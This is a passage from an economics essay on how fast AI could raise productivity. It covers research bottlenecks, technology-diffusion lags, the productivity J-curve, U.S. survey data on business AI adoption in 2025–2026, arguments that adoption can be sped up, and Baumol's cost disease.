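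Physical bottlenecks have a similar effect. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a version of the equation in which thinking accounts for 70 percent of research input, and physical work and equipment for 30 percent. If the physical part did not grow, technology would rise about 8-fold in ten years. They also try a formula, suggested by Trammell, for research that depends on experiments done one after another. Growth then depends on the logarithm of effort, and a ten-million-fold increase in effort raises growth from 1.5 to 19.6 percent a year. This calculation ignores the fact that ideas get harder to find, and they concede that including this effect would make a century of progress in a decade much less certain.

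### How quickly people adopt new technology

The historical record suggests long lags outside the loop. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. That average is too long an estimate for American companies adopting AI, because it includes many poor countries and newer technologies have spread faster than older ones.

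Adoption can also lower measured productivity at first. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson explain that a technology such as computing needs new business processes, training and organization. Companies pay for this work up front, but statisticians mostly do not count the result as output. Suppose a firm with 100 employees assigns 10 of them to reorganizing its work around AI for two years. Its measured output per worker falls by about 10 percent, although it is building something valuable. When the new system starts to work, output rises without a matching rise in measured inputs, so measured productivity growth overstates the true growth. A graph of measured productivity therefore dips and then climbs, like the letter J.

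Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that American productivity was 15.9 percent higher at the end of 2017 than official figures showed, after counting the hidden investments that accompany computer hardware and software. Some of the apparent delay in AI's early productivity gains could therefore be measurement error. But reorganization still takes time, so better measurement would not remove the whole delay.

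In U.S. surveys, most businesses were still not using AI in early 2026. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17 and 20 percent of businesses used it from December 2025 to May 2026. Larger firms use it more. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), 18 percent of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, but weighting firms by their number of employees raises the share to 32 percent.

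Individual workers seem to be ahead of their employers in using AI. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the 18 percent of firms using AI at the end of 2025 with the roughly 41 percent of individuals in a survey who said they used generative AI for work. The figures count different things, since an employee may use a chatbot that the company has not made part of any business process. This can save the employee time without changing how the company is organized.

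Trends in business use of AI are harder to read because the Census Bureau changed its survey question. Until November 2025, it asked whether firms used AI to produce goods or services. It now asks about any business function, including accounting and marketing, so part of any rise across that date comes from the wording. Allen notes that before the change, the adoption rate had grown by 68 percent in a year.

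Firms' plans suggest steady growth. The Federal Reserve (2026) found that at the beginning of 2025, about 9 percent of firms planned to use AI within six months, and adoption at the end of June matched that figure. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* analyses a later survey, in which firms expected adoption to rise from 18 to 22 percent in six months. At that pace, adoption would take almost eight years to reach 80 percent. Engineered corn took 13 years from its first sales to cover that share of American corn land. Adoption often speeds up after a slow start, so eight years could be too long, but the measure is also very undemanding, because using AI for one business function is enough to count.

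AI's effect on productivity depends on how many firms adopt it and how much they gain. If adoption rose by 8 percentage points a year among firms of average size, and each became 20 percent more productive, total productivity would grow an extra 1.6 percent a year. That would more than double the 1.25 percent growth in MacAskill and Moorhouse's baseline, but it would still be far less than a century of progress in a decade.

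### Whether AI can speed up adoption

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) argues that the speed of human and organizational change will limit AI's effect on society more than the speed of progress in its capabilities will. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, had also argued that adoption would be slow. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, and points out that use lags decades behind innovation in some fields, largely for safety reasons.

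Kapoor and colleagues expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, so their position is mainly about lags outside the loop. They also have doubts about the loop itself, because they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose answers a computer can check and its performance on open-ended work. When they had leading AI agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Research with checkable results can still drive much of AI progress, and AI has already solved famous problems in mathematics, but a fully automated loop would also need AI to choose good questions.

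They think slow adoption can be sped up. If AI finds drugs faster than companies can test them, they want to know how to improve testing, for instance by replacing some of it with computer simulation or by redesigning how regulators work. They criticize both people who treat existing institutions as fixed and people who assume that superintelligence will remove every obstacle. Governments can therefore shorten a lag that depends on rules and organization, though perhaps not as fast as AI research moves.

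MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons to expect less delay. With abundant AI labour, researchers could plan each experiment in far more detail, get more from the data, and replace some experiments with simulations. High profits would attract money for equipment and robots. Slow permits would sacrifice a lot of growth, and if one country waived them, it could soon have most of the world's industry. Competition would then push other countries to follow.

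They also argue that a few slow fields need not hold back the average. Even with no progress in medicine or particle physics, advances in mathematics, computer science and computational biology could add up to a century of progress. This argument is good for the total amount of new knowledge but weaker for measured productivity, which depends on how people spend their money.

If half of all spending goes to a sector where productivity grows 20 percent a year, and half to one where it grows 1 percent, average growth is 10.5 percent. But as the first sector's products get cheaper, people may not buy enough extra to keep spending on them constant. If that sector's share falls to 10 percent, average growth drops to 2.9 percent, although neither sector has slowed. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Farming is the classic example, since its enormous productivity gains helped shrink it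 to less than 1 percent of the American economy. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that this can happen to productivity figures.

The 13 percent threshold in Davidson and colleagues depends on the same issue. Their basic model keeps each task's share of spending constant, so tasks that only people can do never become a bottleneck. They believe such bottlenecks matter in reality, and cite work by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti in which growth from AI trails off as more AI workers are put on the tasks they can already do. But they also find that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. In a hospital, AI would have to learn more of the work, and doctors, patients and regulators would have to let it do that work.
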